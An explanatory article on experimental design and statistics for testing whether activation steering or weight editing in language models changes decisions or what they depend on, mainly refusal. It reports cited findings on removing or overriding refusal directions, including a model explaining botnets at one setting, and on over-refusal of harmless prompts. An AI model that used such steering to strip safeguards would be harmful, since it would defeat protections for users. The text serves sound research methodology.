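# Testing whether steering a language model changes its decisions or what those decisions depend on

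## What it means to change a decision and to change what it depends on

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Many uses of these models involve decisions, such as whether to answer a request, which applicant to shortlist, or how to divide a sum of money. Researchers can alter these decisions by changing either the numbers a model computes while it runs or the stored numbers it uses to compute them.

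Steering a language model may make a decision more or less common for all prompts alike. It may also change how strongly the decision depends on something in the prompt, such as how much harm a request would do. Counting how often the model makes the decision before and after steering cannot show which of these changes occurred, and many of the claims people most want to make about a steered model are about what its decisions depend on.

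### Steering by contrastive activation addition

Most current models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. The model turns the token into a list of numbers, often a few thousand of them. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, and the model calculates its probabilities for the next token from the final list. The lists at each stage are the model's activations, which vary with the prompt, while the weights that the layers use to transform them stay fixed after training.

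Steering changes the activations and leaves the weights alone. It rests on the observation that many concepts and behaviours correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of activations, so that moving along a direction gives more or less of the behaviour. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, set out the standard recipe. They took multiple-choice questions and wrote each one twice, ending once with the letter of the answer that displays a behaviour, such as refusing, and once with the letter of the opposite answer. They ran the model on both sets, recorded the activations at that letter in one chosen layer, averaged each set and subtracted:

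*v* = (average activation with the behaviour) − (average activation with its opposite)

Because the two versions of a question share everything except the answer, most of what the question itself contributes cancels out. What remains, *v*, is the steering vector. While the model writes its reply to a new prompt, the experimenter replaces each activation *h* in the chosen layer with

*h*′ = *h* + *m* × *v*

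where *m* is the steering strength. A negative *m* pushes towards the opposite behaviour. The choice of layer matters (layer 13 worked best in the smaller of the two Llama 2 models that Panickssery and colleagues steered), and so does restraint, since large strengths spoil the text. On 50 refusal questions that had played no part in building the vector, the larger model gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78 without steering, 0.86 at strength +1 and 0.56 at strength −1.

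### Editing weights and erasing concepts

A weight edit changes a model's stored numbers, so the model needs no further intervention when it runs. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced a model's recall of facts to components in its middle layers, then modified the weights there to change individual facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes the target of such an edit as a triplet, such as ("Rome", "is located in", "Italy"). The edit should hold however the user phrases the question and leave the rest of the model's knowledge unchanged.

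Concept erasure removes information about a concept from the activations. After gender is successfully erased, for example, a classifier that reads the activations can no longer work out the gender of the person in the text. Linear classifiers multiply each number in the activation by a fixed coefficient and add up the results. *LEACE* (2023) shows that none of them can beat a constant guess if, and only if, the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. This guarantee does not cover the network's later layers, which are not linear and may still recover the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that some linear scores can still rank examples by the concept even when the averages are equal.

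These categories overlap somewhat. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) include a weight edit that stops layers from writing along a chosen direction, which in effect erases a concept by changing the weights. They also found that adding a vector is the most popular form of steering, and that most methods apply the same intervention to every prompt.

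Steering can change what a decision depends on without a weight edit, even though it adds the same constant for every prompt. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes steering and weight editing as changes to the same formula, *Wh* + *b*, in which a component of a layer multiplies the incoming activation *h* by the weights *W* and adds a constant *b*. Steering changes only *b*, while the effect of an edit to *W* varies with *h*, and therefore with the prompt. However, the change to *b* still passes through all the remaining layers and the final step that turns scores into probabilities, so the same change can make the model refuse one prompt and leave its decision on another unchanged. Whether it does so must be tested by experiment.

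### Shift, dependence and difference in differences

An invented model refuses 10% of harmless requests and 60% of harmful ones. Harm is the input factor, the feature of the prompt that the experimenter varies. The dependence of refusal on harm is how much the refusal rate changes when only the harm changes, here 50 percentage points. Three different interventions produce three steered versions of this model.

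| Version | Harmless refused | Harmful refused | Dependence on harm | Change in dependence | Refusals among 300 harmless and 500 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 10% | 60% | 50 points | – | 330 |
| Steered, 30/80 | 30% | 80% | 50 points | 0 | 490 |
| Steered, 10/90 | 10% | 90% | 80 points | +30 points | 480 |
| Steered, 60/60 | 60% | 60% | 0 points | −50 points | 480 |

The 30/80 version shows a pure shift: refusals rise by 20 points whether or not the request is harmful. In the 10/90 version refusal depends more strongly on harm than before, and in the 60/60 version it no longer depends on harm at all. The "change in dependence" column holds the quantity that separates them, the difference in differences:

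(harmful − harmless, with steering) − (harmful − harmless, without steering)

Subtracting the effect of steering on harmless requests from its effect on harmful ones gives the same answer. For the 10/90 version, that is 30 − 0 = 30 points. Statisticians call a nonzero result an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (steering) depends on another (harm).

The last column shows that an average can hide how an intervention changes the model's response to harm. On a test set of 300 harmless and 500 harmful requests, the 10/90 and 60/60 versions each refuse 480, and the 30/80 version refuses 490. An evaluator who recorded only the totals would find the three interventions nearly identical, even though the 10/90 version has sharpened the model's response to harm and the 60/60 version has eliminated it. A different mix of requests would make the totals differ more, but those differences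 would reflect the choice of mix. Testing only harmful requests doesn't solve the problem either, because a model that refuses 90% of them could refuse any share of harmless ones.

Real interventions produce the same ambiguity. *C-ΔΘ* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compared ordinary steering with an edit to a small share of the weights, and reported refusals of harmless and harmful prompts separately. The results below are for two of its models on prompts about crime.

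| Model and intervention | Harmless refused | Harmful refused | Dependence on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unaltered | 1.2% | 42.2% | 41.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, steered | 25.0% | 84.6% | 59.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, weights edited | 2.6% | 83.6% | 81.0 points |
| Gemma-3-4B, unaltered | 1.4% | 34.8% | 33.4 points |
| Gemma-3-4B, steered | 68.0% | 90.2% | 22.2 points |
| Gemma-3-4B, weights edited | 2.8% | 90.8% | 88.0 points |

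Within each model, steering and editing produce almost the same refusal rate on harmful prompts but different rates on harmless ones. Measured in percentage points, steering with a fixed vector made refusal depend more on harm in Llama and less in Gemma, a difference we would not expect from adding the same vector to every prompt. The edit's advantage is partly due to tuning, because Kasliwal and colleagues chose its strength under a cap on refusals of harmless prompts.

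The input factor can also be an instruction. Panickssery and colleagues ran their refusal questions with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that told the model to display either refusal or its opposite. Without steering, the refusing answer had an average probability of 0.95 under the first instruction and 0.74 under the second, a gap of 0.21. The gap was 0.09 at strength +1, which steers towards refusal, and 0.41 at strength −1, which steers away from it. They used these figures to show that steering adds to what prompting achieves, but steering towards refusal also seems to have made the answer depend less on the instruction. The evidence for this is weak, because there were only fifty questions and a probability of 0.95 has little room to rise.

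Some researchers have deliberately tried to change what a decision depends on. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, criticized plain refusal vectors for raising refusals on all prompts. They instead added the vector only when the prompt's activations matched a pattern typical of harmful requests. In the open model Hermes 2 Pro, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 19.3% to 83.3% and refusals of harmless ones from 1.0% to 2.4%, a difference in differences of 62.6 points. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, adjust the steering strength for each token instead of turning it on or off.

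In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) went the opposite way, towards the 60/60 case, by trying to make the steering setting alone determine whether the model refuses. Contrastive activation addition does not achieve this, because it adds to whatever amount of the refusal direction the prompt has already produced. Their method replaces that amount with a fixed one. When asked to build a botnet, a request it would normally refuse, Llama 3 8B explained what a botnet is at setting 0. At setting 1, it declined to give career advice. The refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts were nearly equal at settings slightly beyond 0 and 1. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that this much control suits only some purposes.

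### Percentage points and log-odds

All the comparisons so far subtract one percentage from another. Log-odds offer a different ruler. The log-odds of a decision are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative:

log-odds = log( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

With natural logarithms, a probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, while 10% and 90% have log-odds of about −2.2 and +2.2. Unlike percentages, log-odds have no minimum or maximum. They also suit language models, which compute a score for each possible token, because the difference between two tokens' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Xu and colleagues used log-odds to measure steering, comparing the probability of an answer that expresses a concept with that of an answer that expresses its opposite. The log-odds changed roughly in proportion to steering strength when the strength was small,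 but the curve bent and then flattened at larger strengths.

Whether a dependence appears to have changed can depend on the scale used to measure it. In the 30/80 version, the rates all shift by the same number of percentage points, but not by the same amount in log-odds.

### Claims about safety, fairness and values

A developer who reports that steering has made a model safer usually means that the model now refuses more of the requests it should refuse and still answers the rest, which is a claim about how its refusals depend on harm. That claim would be false of the 60/60 version, which refuses no more harmful requests than the unsteered model, even though its total refusals rise from 330 to 480. There is also a reason inside the models to distinguish changing decisions from changing what they depend on. *HARC* (2026), following earlier work, extracts one direction that encodes whether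 a request is harmful and a distinct one that drives refusal. Steering along the refusal direction could therefore raise refusals without changing the model's representation of harm.

Fairness work usually aims to eliminate a decision's dependence on a protected attribute. *LEACE* describes popular notions of fairness as requiring that protected attributes not causally affect predictions. Suppose a hiring model shortlists 40% of men and 30% of otherwise identical women, and steering raises the rates to 60% and 50%. An audit that looks only at women will record a 20-point improvement, even though the gap between men and women is still 10 points. Showing that a classifier can no longer read gender from one layer is also not enough, because the claim is about decisions. Testing it requires varying the applicant's gender and comparing the resulting decisions.

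Claims about values also tend to concern what a decision responds to, though they are harder to pin down. A model that gives away more money after steering may be giving more to everyone or more to those in greater need, and only the latter looks much like concern for need. The model may also be responding to something nobody intended. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors meant to move a model's judgement of behaviour between "taboo", "normal" and "expected". When they reassigned the answer letters, the effect followed the old letters more than the meanings.

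Even a well-measured change in what a decision depends on describes only how the model's outputs vary with its inputs. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied vectors that reliably changed answers in two language tasks. They found that the vectors worked only when they were many times larger than the activation change the model itself makes when it performs the task. The steered model gave the right answers, but its activations at the layer where the vector was added did not match the ones that normally lead to those answers.

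## Stating the claim and designing the experiment

The claim "steering changes what the model cares about" is hard to refute because almost any difference between a steered and an unsteered model could count as evidence for it. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* (Rohrer and Arslan, 2021) describes the same problem in psychology, where researchers often predict that something "matters more" for one group of people than for another. Two researchers can test the same prediction in different ways on the same data and reach opposite conclusions without either making an arithmetic mistake.

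### A claim that can fail

A claim that could turn out false has to name the decision, the input factor and the range over which it varies, the scale, the population of prompts, the expected direction and the smallest change that would matter. For a vector meant to make refusal depend more on harm, it might read:

*Across English requests for instructions, adding the vector at strength 1 increases the difference in log-odds of refusal between property crimes and household tasks by at least 0.5.*

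Leaving out any part makes the claim easier to defend. If the range is missing, a researcher could point to whichever contrast came out well, such as burglary against gardening, and ignore the others. If the smallest change is missing, a difference of 0.01 could count as a success in a large enough experiment. Setting the smallest change at 0.5 is a judgement about what matters in practice. A change of that size would raise a refusal rate from 50% to about 62%.

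*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies this discipline to simpler claims, each saying that a specific edit to a prompt changes how often a model shows some behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. For example, one claim is that renaming a function's parameters from max/min to a/b changes how often the model misstates the function's range. A claim counts as true if the measured change was 50 points or more and as false if it was 15 or less, so borderline results count as neither. A claim about changed dependence can use the same kind of thresholds, applied to a difference in differences.

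Many steering results fall short of this because they concern only one of the two factors. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a model played the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide $100. It gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with an altruism vector at strength 3. To test whether steering makes gifts depend more on need, the experimenters would have to vary the recipient's need and predict, for example, that steering widens the gap between gifts to poor and comfortable recipients by at least $10.

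Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, came closer. They offered a model gambles with an even chance of winning an amount *G* or losing an amount *L*, and fitted

log-odds of accepting = β₀ + β_G × *G* + β_L × *L*

Tak and colleagues defined loss aversion as −β_L/β_G, the extra gain needed to offset each extra dollar of loss, and predicted from human studies that fear would raise it. Defining the quantity in advance makes the result easier to judge. When they steered with a fear vector, the model accepted a gamble only if the gain exceeded what the loss alone would require by a roughly fixed amount. They call this consistent with higher loss sensitivity, but they had defined loss aversion as a ratio, not a fixed amount. When they used a prompt to induce fear instead, the model rejected every gamble and they could not estimate the ratio. The inputs and steering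 strengths have to allow both answers, because a decision that never varies can't show what it depends on.

### Changed slope or changed correlation

Rohrer and Arslan point out that "matters more" can mean a steeper slope or a higher correlation. The slope *b* is how much the outcome changes for each unit of the input, so it measures dependence. The correlation *r* measures how closely the outcomes follow a straight line. With one input, the two are related by

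*r* = *b* × σ_x / √(*b*² × σ_x² + σ_res²)

where σ_x is the standard deviation of the input (a measure of its spread) and σ_res is the standard deviation of whatever variation in the outcome the input does not explain. The correlation can therefore change because the slope changed, because the inputs were more varied, or because the outcomes became less noisy. In Rohrer and Arslan's simulated example, each day of working from home adds 0.40 productive hours for parents and 0.16 for other employees. The correlation is 0.13 in both groups, because parents' hours also vary more for other reasons.

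Suppose a model divides money among recipients whose need has a standard deviation of 3 points. The figures below are invented.

| Version | Extra dollars per point of need | Unexplained variation (standard deviation) | Correlation of gift with need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | $2 | $8 | 0.6 |
| Steered with vector A | $2 | $4.50 | 0.8 |
| Steered with vector B | $4 | $16 | 0.6 |

Only vector B changed how much giving depended on need. Vector A made the gifts less erratic, which steering can plausibly do, since *Persona Vectors in Games* reports that the model's responses varied less from trial to trial at high steering strengths. A researcher who compared correlations would wrongly conclude that vector A had made giving more responsive to need and that vector B had had no effect.

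*Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (Cho, 2026) provides an example. People usually take "some" to imply "not all", but seldom take "warm" to imply "not hot". Cho studied 121 such word pairs in four models, shifting the activations for every sentence by the same amount towards the "not all" kind of reading. That reading became much more common, but the rank correlation between the items' scores before and after steering was close to zero in every model (between −0.02 and 0.05). Cho concluded that uniform steering "collapses item-level variation". The near-zero correlation shows that steering scrambled the order of the items, but not how far apart their scores ended up or how much the reading still depended on the strength of the implication. Fitting a slope against human ratings of the same words, with and without steering, would measure that dependence more directly.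 Cho's outcome was also the similarity between sets of activations rather than a decision made by the model.

Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) fitted slopes in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*. English verbs differ in how strongly they favour "gave a book to her" over "gave her a book". The researchers built steering vectors from sentences containing 22 such verbs, added them to Llama-2-13B, and plotted the model's preference between the two structures against the bias of the verb used to build each vector. The line rose with the original vectors. It fell when they edited the vectors so that each verb's encoded bias *b* became 1 − *b*, and was essentially flat when they gave every verb the same extreme bias. The fitted lines support the statement that the slope itself changed, which is stronger than the researchers' description of the reversal as inverting a correlation.

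### Existing groups or a manipulated input

A steering effect can differ between harmful and harmless prompts without harm being the reason. VanderWeele (2009), in *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, separates two claims that look almost identical in a regression. Let *Y* be the decision, let *s* be 1 with steering and 0 without, and let *x* be 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. Effect modification means that the effect of steering differs between prompts that already happen to be harmful or harmless:

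E[*Y*(*s*=1) − *Y*(*s*=0) | *x*=1] ≠ E[*Y*(*s*=1) − *Y*(*s*=0) | *x*=0]

where E stands for an average and the bar means "among prompts with". Causal interaction means that the effect of steering changes when the experimenter sets the harm as well:

E[*Y*(*s*=1, *x*=1) − *Y*(*s*=0, *x*=1)] ≠ E[*Y*(*s*=1, *x*=0) − *Y*(*s*=0, *x*=0)]

VanderWeele gives the example of a blood-pressure drug whose effect differs by hair colour because hair colour is associated with a gene that influences the drug's effect. Dyeing a patient's hair would not change what the drug does.

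*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports an effect-modification result for steering. Removing a model's refusal direction cut refusals of harmful prompts from 68% to 20% and left refusals of benign prompts at 0%. The two effects differ by 48 points, but the benign rate could not fall below 0%, and separate collections of harmful and benign prompts can also differ in topic, phrasing and length. The figures are a reasonable guide to the effect of steering on similar collections, but much weaker evidence that making a given request more harmful would increase the effect of steering on it.

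*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives an example of a hidden third variable. It describes a fixed vector that was built to favour correct answers but favoured whichever answer, correct or wrong, was already more probable under Gemma-3-4B. An experimenter who sorted the questions by topic might find that steering helps on one topic and hurts on another, even though the topics differ only in how often the model is right before steering.

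Adding control variables to the regression only partly solves the problem, and it is easy to do badly. Rohrer and Arslan simulated a stress-reduction programme that seemed to work better for more neurotic people, with an interaction coefficient of 0.38. Controlling for gender in the usual way only lowered the coefficient to 0.33. It dropped to −0.02 when they also let the programme's effect differ by gender. This was the correct result, because the simulated effect depended on gender rather than neuroticism. Similarly, a researcher who worries that harmful prompts are longer needs to include a steering-by-length term as well as length.

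Rohrer and Arslan suggest asking whether intervening on the third variable would change the effect. A company deciding where to switch steering on may not need to answer this, because it only needs to know which kinds of request steering works for. Anyone who claims that steering altered the model's response to harm does need to answer it, and the most direct way is to manipulate both factors.

### Building the prompts and running every condition

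The experiment starts with minimal pairs. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) builds them by keeping the frame of a harmful instruction, such as "Write a tutorial on how to …", and replacing the harmful action and object with benign ones. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), both prompts in a pair name the same event or institution, but the benign one asks for a factual explanation and the harmful one asks for advocacy, so a model cannot tell them apart by topic alone. The paper also places alarming words in innocent settings, such as "shoot" in a competitive game, to separate the harm in a request from the vocabulary that usually comes with it.

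However, no edit to a text changes only one thing. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions and found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time, compared with 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence. They recommend comparing every edit with a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the tokens, because larger paraphrases change more answers. On one triage question, the rate rose from 6% to 14% as the altered share went from 5% to 60%. When they applied this comparison to an earlier study of gender and writing style in medical prompts, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. Having a language model write the pairs does not avoid the problem, because *RATE* (2024) found that such rewrites also alter grammar, tone and other features they were supposed to leave unchanged. Its remedy is to compare rewrites only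 with other rewrites, which adds more noise but puts it in both texts.

The experiment should include the paraphrases in every steering condition. Steering might make the model more sensitive to any change of wording, which would make more answers flip between the harmless and harmful prompts even if harm had no larger effect. Measuring the direction of each change helps because changes that push some answers up and others down tend to cancel in the average.

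The experimenter then assigns wordings at random. Each pair gets a randomly chosen frame and order of answer options, and keeps them in both its versions and at every steering strength, so that neither harm nor steering goes along with a particular wording. (Reassigning the answer labels, as Gao and colleagues did with the vector held fixed, is a further check.)

The test prompts must be separate from the prompts used to build the vector and to choose its layer and strength. Holding out whole frames and topics is best, because a new request in a frame already used differs little from the earlier prompts. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors built from prompts that elicit a writing style, and found that their effects dropped significantly when the model was summarizing text or writing emails. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering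 Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors built with seven prompt variations, which is a way to learn how much a result depends on the particular vector.

Finally, the model answers every prompt at several steering strengths, including zero. *CBMAS* (2026) raises the strength in fixed steps and ends each prompt just before the letter of a two-way choice, so the next token is the decision. It repeats the procedure with control directions. With 200 minimal pairs and strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the main experiment takes 200 × 2 × 5 = 2,000 runs. The number of pairs needed depends on how much the effect varies between them.

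### The regression and the difference within each pair

For one steering strength compared with zero, the regression is

*y* = β₀ + β₁*S* + β₂*X* + β₃(*S* × *X*) + *u* + error

Here *y* is the log-odds of refusing, *S* is 1 with steering and 0 without, and *X* is 1 for the harmful version of a pair and 0 for the harmless one. The term *u* varies by pair and accounts for whatever makes the model more or less likely to refuse both versions. β₁ is the effect of steering on harmless prompts, and β₂ is the effect of harm without steering. The claim is about β₃, which measures how much steering changes the effect of harm. If β₃ is zero, steering only shifts the log-odds of refusing by the same amount for harmful and harmless prompts.

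The same quantity comes from subtraction within each pair. An invented pair might have these log-odds of refusal:

| | Harmless version | Harmful version | Effect of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | −2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| With steering | −1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

The difference in differences for this pair is

*D* = (2.0 − (−1.5)) − (0.5 − (−2.0)) = 3.5 − 2.5 = 1.0

If every pair appears in all four conditions, the average of *D* across the pairs exactly equals the ordinary least-squares estimate of β₃. Computing *D* for each pair also shows the spread. An average of 1.0 could come from pairs that are all near 1.0, or from a few large values among many near zero. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation of *D* divided by the square root of the number of pairs. Pairs that share a frame or topic are not independent. Clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars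 to Evals* (2024) describes for related questions, correct for this.

For an input with many levels, such as the size of a loss in dollars, *X* is a number and β₃ is the change in slope. Estimating a separate β₃ for each steering strength is safer than treating strength as a number too. Treating it as a number assumes that each increase in strength has the same effect, but log-odds often stop rising in proportion at larger strengths.

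### What a model allows that a human trial does not

Each prompt can serve as its own control, because a language model can answer it in every condition with no memory of the others. Drug trials have to compare different groups of patients, or treat the same patients at different times and account for effects that carry over from one treatment to the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons generally, because the variation that two conditions share cancels when one result is subtracted from the other.

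Experimenters can also read the probability of each answer instead of sampling one. For a one-token decision, this removes sampling noise, and the remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether the chosen prompts represent the others. It also detects effects that barely show up in a count of answers. When Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether the subject of a biography was a professor or a nurse, changing the subject from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit. But the answers flipped only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase, because most biographies were far from the borderline between the two answers.

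These probabilities are less trustworthy when the model would normally reply in sentences. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities matched written answers very poorly in models trained to follow instructions, especially on sensitive questions where refusal was likely. Refusal experiments use questions of this kind. Steering might also change how well the first token matches the rest of the reply, so the experimenter should compare probabilities with full written answers in every steered condition as well as the unsteered one.

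Decisions made after long reasoning are even harder to test, because the model samples its reasoning token by token and one early choice of words can lead to a different decision. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that a single sampled chain of reasoning is inadequate for causal claims, and that researchers should study the distribution of chains that a prompt produces. In their study of résumé screening, they generated 500 chains for each of eight résumés under each of four names, or 16,000 in total. Testing five steering strengths this way would take 80,000 chains. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses the same random numbers for the runs being compared, which removes part of the difference due to chance. This probably helps less once the two texts have diverged.

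Steering a model while it reasons also changes the text it later reads. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) steered a model towards positive or negative states while it dealt with one of two meaningless "zones", then switched the steering off and let it choose between them. The words the model had written under steering shifted its choice, but an effect remained even when all the visible text was identical. An experimenter could separate the effect of the text from the other effects of steering by having the steered and unsteered models continue from the same reasoning. However, a model may treat reasoning it didn't write differently from its own. Macar and colleagues found that sentences inserted from elsewhere had small, unstable effects on decisions, while sentences resampled from the model itself had larger effects.

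Even if the experimenter runs every condition, the result may not generalise. The average of *D* describes the pairs tested and, if the experimenter sampled them well, the population they came from. Testing more pairs in the same ten frames makes the estimate for those frames more precise, but it reveals little about an eleventh frame or a long conversation. The experimenter can at least show how much the result depends on the frame by varying the frames widely and reporting *D* for each one.

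### An input factor that steering should leave alone

Even a convincing β₃ could reflect a general change in sensitivity. If steering made the model more confident and multiplied all its log-odds by 1.4, the effect of harm in the example above would rise from 2.5 to 3.5, and every other effect would grow by the same factor. Broad side effects like this are a realistic concern. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering altered 67 behaviours in three models and found that a single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects, compared with 10% or less for the largest pattern in text from the unsteered models.

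The remedy is to vary a second input factor, *Z*, which affects the decision but whose effect the claim predicts steering will not change. For refusal, *Z* could be a system prompt that restricts the assistant to billing questions. Running each pair with and without that restriction adds two terms of interest to the regression:

*y* = β₀ + β₁*S* + β₂*X* + β₃(*S* × *X*) + β₄*Z* + β₅(*S* × *Z*) + *u* + error

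Suppose the restriction raises the log-odds of refusal by 2.0 without steering. A general stretch of 40% would make β₃ equal to 1.0 and β₅ equal to 0.8. If steering changed only the response to harm, β₃ would still be 1.0 but β₅ would be close to zero. The experimenter should estimate the difference between β₃/β₂ and β₅/β₄ and its uncertainty, because a nonsignificant β₅ may only mean that the experiment was too small.

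The comparison factor needs a sizeable effect of its own. Yang and colleagues used one that should not matter. They added one year to a patient's age and asked the model whether the patient was male. On four of their five measures, this change had no significant effect beyond that of a paraphrase, whereas swapping the patient's gender changed 87% of the answers. The age change is a good check for false alarms, but it cannot reveal a general stretch, because multiplying an effect of zero by 1.4 still gives zero.

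## Choosing the scale on which effects are compared

A difference in differences treats two changes as equal if they are the same size in the chosen units, but the same changes can be unequal in other units. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a 100-kilometre drive. Increasing the speed from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while increasing it from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14, although both increases are 10 km/h. Similarly, two changes that are equal in percentage points can be unequal in log-odds.

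### How a curve can create an interaction

The classic statement of the problem comes from memory research. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) argues that a response rate is interesting only because it reflects an underlying quantity, such as how much information a person has retained. The rate rises with that quantity, but not necessarily in a straight line.

In Loftus's invented experiment, people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and recall falls further in the second condition. Loftus drew four rising curves that might connect the quality of the stored information to the recall rate. For the same four recall rates, two of the curves imply that people lose more information in the second condition, one implies that they lose the same amount in both, and one implies that they lose more in the first. The recall rates alone therefore cannot establish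 which condition produces faster forgetting. An interaction that disappears under some order-preserving change of scale, as this one does, is called a removable interaction.

The curve relating log-odds to probability is known exactly, so the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose an input raises the log-odds of a decision from −3 to −1, and steering adds the same constant whether or not the input is present.

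| Steering adds | Log-odds without and with the input | Probability without and with the input | Input's effect in log-odds | Input's effect in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3, −1 | 0.05, 0.27 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 2 | −1, 1 | 0.27, 0.73 | 2 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 1, 3 | 0.73, 0.95 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 3, 5 | 0.95, 0.99 | 2 | 0.04 |

An experimenter comparing probabilities would report that steering doubled the decision's dependence on the input, left it unchanged or almost eliminated it, depending only on the steering strength. The small effect in the last row is a ceiling effect, because the probability has almost no room left to rise. A floor effect is the equivalent near zero. Researchers often watch for these effects, but Wagenmakers and colleagues regard them as one symptom of a more general problem. The table shows why, since its largest effect, 0.46, appears in the middle of the range,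 where neither probability is near a limit.

A shift of this kind could explain one of the results in the first section. In Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, the refusing answer had a probability of 0.95 when the model was instructed to refuse and 0.74 when it was instructed not to. Adding about 1.1 to both log-odds would narrow the gap from 0.21 to 0.09, and subtracting about 1.4 would widen it to 0.41. These match the gaps they found with steering, so those gaps are not evidence that steering changed how much the answer depended on the instruction.

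### The refusal examples on both scales

We have to choose a scale before we can say whether steering changed how much a model's refusals depend on harm. The invented model in the first section refused 10% of harmless requests and 60% of harmful ones, and one steered version raised these rates to 30% and 80%. In percentage points, this was a pure shift, because both rates rose by 20 points. In log-odds, steering added 1.35 for harmless requests but only 0.98 for harmful ones, so the dependence on harm fell from 2.60 to 2.23.

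The choice can even reverse a result. The table below converts the refusal rates that Kasliwal and colleagues reported for prompts about crime.

| Model and intervention | Dependence on harm in percentage points | Dependence on harm in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unaltered | 41.0 | 4.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, steered | 59.6 | 2.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, weights edited | 81.0 | 5.25 |
| Gemma-3-4B, unaltered | 33.4 | 3.63 |
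| Gemma-3-4B, steered | 22.2 | 1.47 |
| Gemma-3-4B, weights edited | 88.0 | 5.84 |

Steering made Llama's refusals depend more on harm when the dependence is measured in percentage points, but less when it is measured in log-odds. On both scales, steering reduced the dependence for Gemma, and editing increased it for both models.

Even when two scales agree, a third may not. The edit raised Llama's refusals from 1.2% to 2.6% for harmless prompts and from 42.2% to 83.6% for harmful ones. Both rates roughly doubled, so comparing ratios would show almost no change in dependence. Few people would judge a safety intervention by ratios, because 1.4 extra refusals per hundred harmless prompts would then count the same as 41 extra refusals per hundred harmful ones. But that choice depends on a judgment about what matters, which can't be derived from the refusal rates alone.

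### Interactions that no change of scale can remove

Suppose instead that steering lowered refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 5% and raised refusals of harmful ones from 60% to 80%. An order-preserving change of scale can alter the size of these changes but not their direction, so it cannot make them equal. This pattern is called a crossover interaction. A change of scale also cannot remove an interaction in which the effect of the input changes direction, as when Zhou, McCoy and Frank edited their steering vectors and a rising line became a falling one.

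Wagenmakers and colleagues added a borderline category for cases in which one of the effects is exactly zero. The steered version that refused 10% of harmless and 90% of harmful requests belongs here, because steering left the harmless rate at 10%. An effect of zero remains zero on every scale, so in theory changing the scale cannot remove the interaction. In practice, this conclusion requires showing that the harmless rate did not change at all, which a nonsignificant difference does not do. The evidence is weakest at a floor or ceiling, because a model that refuses 0% of benign prompts before and after an intervention may have become much less likely to refuse them without any change in the measured rate.

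Crossovers are uncommon, at least in psychology. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant two-by-two interactions from one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and classified only four as nonremovable. They also showed graphs of invented results to 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, and only four recognised that a removable interaction was removable.

Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, give a simple rule for telling the cases apart. A two-by-two experiment has three effects: the average effect of steering, the average effect of harm and the interaction. The smallest of the three always depends on the scale. To see why for the interaction, let *d*₀ be the effect of steering on harmless requests and *d*₁ its effect on harmful ones. Apart from a common factor,

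average effect of steering = *d*₀ + *d*₁

interaction = *d*₁ − *d*₀

The difference is larger in absolute value than the sum only if *d*₀ and *d*₁ have opposite signs, that is, when steering raises refusals for one kind of request and lowers them for the other. The same reasoning applies to harm. An interaction larger than either of the two average effects is therefore a crossover. For the steered Llama model, the corresponding values are 66 points for steering, 101 for harm and 19 for the interaction, so the interaction is removable.

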